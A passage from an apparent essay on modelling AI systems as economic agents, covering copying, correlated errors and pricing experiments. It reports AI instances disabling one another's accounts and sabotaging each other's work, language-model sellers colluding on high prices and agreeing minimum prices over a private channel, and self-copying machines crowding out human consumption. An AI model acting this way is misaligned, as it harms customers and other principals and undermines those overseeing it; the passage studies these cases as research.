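But an economist may have to include the delegate's preferences as well. Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a game in which people choose their AI systems' preferences and the systems then bargain. Suppose Ann and Bob each send a system to agree on how to split £100, and get nothing if the talks fail. If only Ann's system refuses less than £60, it can get her £60. If both systems refuse less than £60, they can't agree, and Ann and Bob get nothing. An economist who modelled only Ann and Bob would expect a deal, since almost any split leaves both better off.

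The third approach makes AI a full participant in the economy. In standard models, people consume and machines absorb investment, and people have preferences where machines have only a technology. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, describes both in the same terms. People and machines each absorb resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and each supply work. If Xₕ is what people absorb and Xₘ is what machines absorb, then

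Xₕ + Xₘ = Y

National accounts can't show which description is right. If an economy produces 100 units and spends 30 on chips and electricity, people may be investing 30 so that they can consume more later, or machines may be absorbing 30. But people investing for their own benefit would stop once it no longer raised their future consumption. In Korinek's framework, by contrast, machines that command resources can keep multiplying, and an economy could exist without people.

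Korinek finds that unproductive machines compete with people for resources, while more productive ones can help support a larger human population. But *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business, explains that machines or enhanced humans could take so much land and other resources in fixed supply that ordinary people would fall below subsistence.

For now, companies decide how much to spend on AI systems, so treating AI as capital predicts the same spending as Korinek's approach with fewer assumptions. Korinek's approach would meet Ross's standard once AI systems directed spending that their owners wanted to stop.

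That could happen without any machine having preferences. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2023 model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines make either goods for people or copies of themselves. If buyers can't reliably tell ordinary machines from mutants that copy themselves faster, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. As with the hawks and doves, selection produces the outcome, whereas in other models choice does.

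### What copying does to the unit

Under any of these approaches, copying makes it harder to say what one unit of AI is. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether to count types of model, instances or groups with shared goals, and suggests looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. A developer can copy only a model's internal settings, or also its instructions, or its whole conversation so far. If a developer copies everything halfway through a negotiation, neither instance has a better claim to be the original. An economist could tell the two instances apart by their accounts but not by their preferences, as with Ann and her sister Beth, who ranked everything alike.

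Instances are also easy to end. If a helper on the Fermat team stopped, another could read its notes and continue, so an economic model of the project might not need to include the replacement.

Copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people let AI systems shop for them, and each system misjudges the value of a product by about £10. If the errors are independent, they nearly cancel out. In general, with n systems whose errors have standard deviation s and correlation r, the average error has standard deviation

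s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

Suppose 10,000 AI shoppers make errors with a standard deviation of £10. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of their average is 10p. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.25, it is £5, and adding more shoppers barely reduces it. Hadfield and Koh warn that prices may then stop reflecting what people want. An economist who treated the shoppers as 10,000 independent consumers would miss this risk.

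Similar reasoning also causes instances to duplicate work. Suppose two instances can each work on one of two lemmas, and finishing both is worth 2 while finishing only one is worth 1. A single planner would assign one lemma to each and get 2. Instances that chose at random would pick the same lemma half the time and average 1.5, but instances that reasoned identically from the same information would always pick the same lemma and get 1.

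Experiments show the same tendency. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 instances started building a game at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another experiment, instances sharing a limited system flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma have a reason to stay silent that two robbers lack. If the copies are certain to choose alike, they will get either two years each or five years each, so silence is better. The same assumption led the absent-minded driver to abandon the plan. But in Anthropic's repeated version of the game, the instances settled on the same strategy and all defected at once, although they could communicate, so choosing alike did not make them act as one agent.

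Copies can cooperate and still be separate agents. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2004 result by Moshe Tennenholtz about players who submit programs that can read each other's code. If each player submits a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else, both programs cooperate. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the other's program would then defect.

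A more direct test compares a group of copies with one instance that has all the group's information. Anthropic split the facts about decisions such as hiring among four instances, so that the facts they all shared favoured the wrong option and the facts known to only one instance favoured the right one. A single instance given every fact was nearly always right. Groups of most models chose correctly in 17% to 36% of cases, but groups of Mythos 5 did so in about 85%. Treating a group as one well-informed agent would therefore have been a fair approximation for Mythos 5 but a poor one for the other models.

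Copies of the same model can work against each other. Anthropic told three instances of one model to rewrite a program, each in a different language, without telling any of them about the other two. Each instance treated the others' interference as deliberate, and they disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts to shut down one another's work. Across 120 runs per model, 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. If an economist counted each trio as one agent because its members shared a model, that agent would appear to keep undoing its own work.

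### Rival sellers with the same model

For the law, the number of agents matters most in pricing. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on prices, but a seller can delegate its pricing to the same model its rivals use without agreeing with anyone. The sellers may then price as one agent or as several.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this in markets where four sellers each let a language model set their price for 200 periods. The models were the cheapest from each of four companies. They were told to maximize long-run profit, and they could see recent prices but couldn't communicate. If the sellers compete, the price should be 1.33 and each should make 0.08 per period. A single owner of all four would charge 2.05 and make 0.20 per period on each.

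One owner and four separate sellers have different reasons to keep the price at 2.05. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34, while each rival's falls to 0.08. A single owner would not do this, because total profit would fall from 0.80 to 0.58. A separate seller would gain 0.14, so it needs a reason to hold back, such as the fear that its rivals will retaliate. If everyone returned to the competitive price, the seller would earn 0.12 less per period than at 2.05, so two periods of retaliation would outweigh the gain.

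Lee measured how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the single owner's. When all four sellers used Claude, profits rose 79% of the way. The figure was 72% for Google's Gemini and 24% for the Chinese model DeepSeek. Sellers using OpenAI's GPT gained nothing because their prices drifted above even the single owner's price and drove customers away.

Sharing a model was neither necessary nor sufficient for sellers to price like one owner. If it made sellers into one agent, all four figures should be high, and mixing models should reduce them. Mixed markets were not significantly less profitable overall, and those that included Gemini, which tended to start with a high price, were more collusive than the single-model markets of the same models. Only markets with one seller on each model were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

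In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) instead varied the sellers' goals and information. Most of the sellers used the same openly available model, DeepSeek-R1. The researchers instructed patient sellers to maximize profit over a long period, and short-sighted sellers to maximize it over a short period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
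| Two patient | 22% |
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient, one using a simple learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One using a larger model, one a smaller | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

The same model could therefore produce competition or high prices, depending on its instructions. Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers make collusion fragile, but the differences that mattered most in their experiments were in patience, data and the type of algorithm. Pairing a larger language model with a smaller one hardly changed the price, which fits Lee's finding that mixing language models does not by itself reduce collusion.

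Other features of a market matter too. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that prices approached the monopoly level under some arrangements and the competitive level under others, including one where sellers saw summaries of past prices. In Anthropic's pricing experiments, instances with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those without one still used a public list to match prices to the penny.

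Separate sellers' prices can stay high for reasons other than fear of retaliation. Hadfield and Koh note that some pricing algorithms seem to collude only because they stop trying lower prices too early. In Lee's markets, sellers using Gemini cut their own prices in response to a new undercut only about one time in five, so retaliation can't have been the whole explanation.

The sellers' unequal profits suggest that they were separate agents. In mixed markets, DeepSeek sellers earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini kept prices high while its rivals charged a few cents less and took its customers. This resembles price leadership among separate firms, in which followers gain more than the leader. Researchers could further test whether the sellers were separate agents by raising one seller's costs, much as the tax was used to distinguish one owner from two.

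The unit that explains the prices may also be a company outside the group of sellers. Hadfield and Koh suggest that a company supplying AI systems could encourage collusion "by selling agents that succeed in supporting supracompetitive prices". The supplier would then have chosen how the software behaved, even though each shop chose its software independently.

### Agents made of agents

If separate sellers can price almost like one owner, a group of AI systems might also become an agent with aims that none of its members has. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) proposes treating a group as an agent when doing so successfully predicts its joint behaviour. This applies Ross's condition to groups. It also allows for degrees of agency, which the paper measures for different voting rules.

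One argument for doubting that agents usually combine into a larger agent is that a system can be impossible to exploit without having a utility function. For example, a well-functioning market can look like a rational agent because nobody can make easy money from it by trading in a circle, but this doesn't show that the market has a utility function.

Suppose Ann and Bob must both approve any trade. One trade would cost Ann £1 and bring Bob £3, so Ann refuses. Another would cost Bob £1 and bring Ann £3, so Bob refuses. Nobody can drain money from the pair, because they never approve a trade that leaves either of them worse off. But each would have been £2 better off if both trades had gone through.

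The pair also has no complete ranking. They reject the first trade, but if it had already happened, Bob would refuse to reverse it. They are not indifferent either. If they were, an extra 50p each would make them accept the trade, but Ann would still refuse.

The reply to this argument is that capable agents wouldn't leave the money unclaimed. Bob could offer Ann £2 to accept the first trade, which would leave each of them £1 better off. The pair could then act as one agent with preferences over who gets what. They would still have to agree on how to share the gains, which their utility functions alone don't determine. They might use a shared idea of fairness to decide.

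The reply works only where members can make such deals and rely on them. The organs of a body can't, and competition law forbids rival sellers to. AI systems can exchange messages quickly and easily, which should help them, but most of Anthropic's groups failed to pool their information even when they had nothing to divide. The evidence so far suggests that groups of AI systems don't automatically become a single agent, and that more capable models can come closer.

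Both sides assume that the members stay the same. A more radical approach models agents as processes that can merge, split and change their boundaries. For example, someone who works with several AI systems might start acting more like a company, or one stage of a supply chain might start to pursue its own business. This approach suits AI instances that operators start and close within an hour. But it is hard to combine with ordinary game theory, which fixes the players until the game ends. It also needs a rule for when a merger or split has happened, because otherwise an economist could redraw the boundaries after every unexpected result.

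### Whose goals and whose responsibility

Aligning an AI system means making it pursue the goals it should. If AI is capital, it has no goals of its own, and the goals that matter are its owner's. If it is a delegate, developers have to align it with its principal, who also seems to be responsible for what it does. Hadfield and Koh consider a scheme in which every AI system that makes contracts is registered to a person or company that must answer for everything it does. But courts seldom hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and someone who gives an instruction such as "go make $1 million" will fail to foresee much of what the system does.

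If AI is an agent in its own right, the law could also let people sue it. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) points out that the law already recognises a collective agent that isn't human, the corporation. Hadfield and Koh note that an AI system would need assets for a court to seize. An operator could also shut down an instance that owed damages and start an identical one, so the debt would have to belong to something more permanent than an instance, such as a registered account.

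Copying changes what alignment has to achieve. Every instance of a model shares its unnoticed flaws, and correcting a flaw in the model can correct it in all of them. But aligning each system with its own principal does not resolve conflicts between principals. The three instances that sabotaged one another's work were each trying to carry out their instructions. Aligning a system with its principal can also leave other people worse off, as when the pricing systems served their sellers well by keeping prices high for customers.

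It is also hard to assign blame for such an outcome. In Lee's markets, the seller whose model led prices up earned less than the sellers that followed, so a law that punished whoever led the increase would miss those who profited most.

Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, distinguishes a population of AI systems with one owner from one owned by many people and organisations. The Fermat team had one owner, so Anthropic could answer for whatever the team did, however many agents an economist counted. When systems have many owners, Baronchelli expects a few platforms to control their own systems tightly, while nobody has the authority to settle disputes between platforms. Someone harmed by the combined result might then find nobody with the power to put it right.
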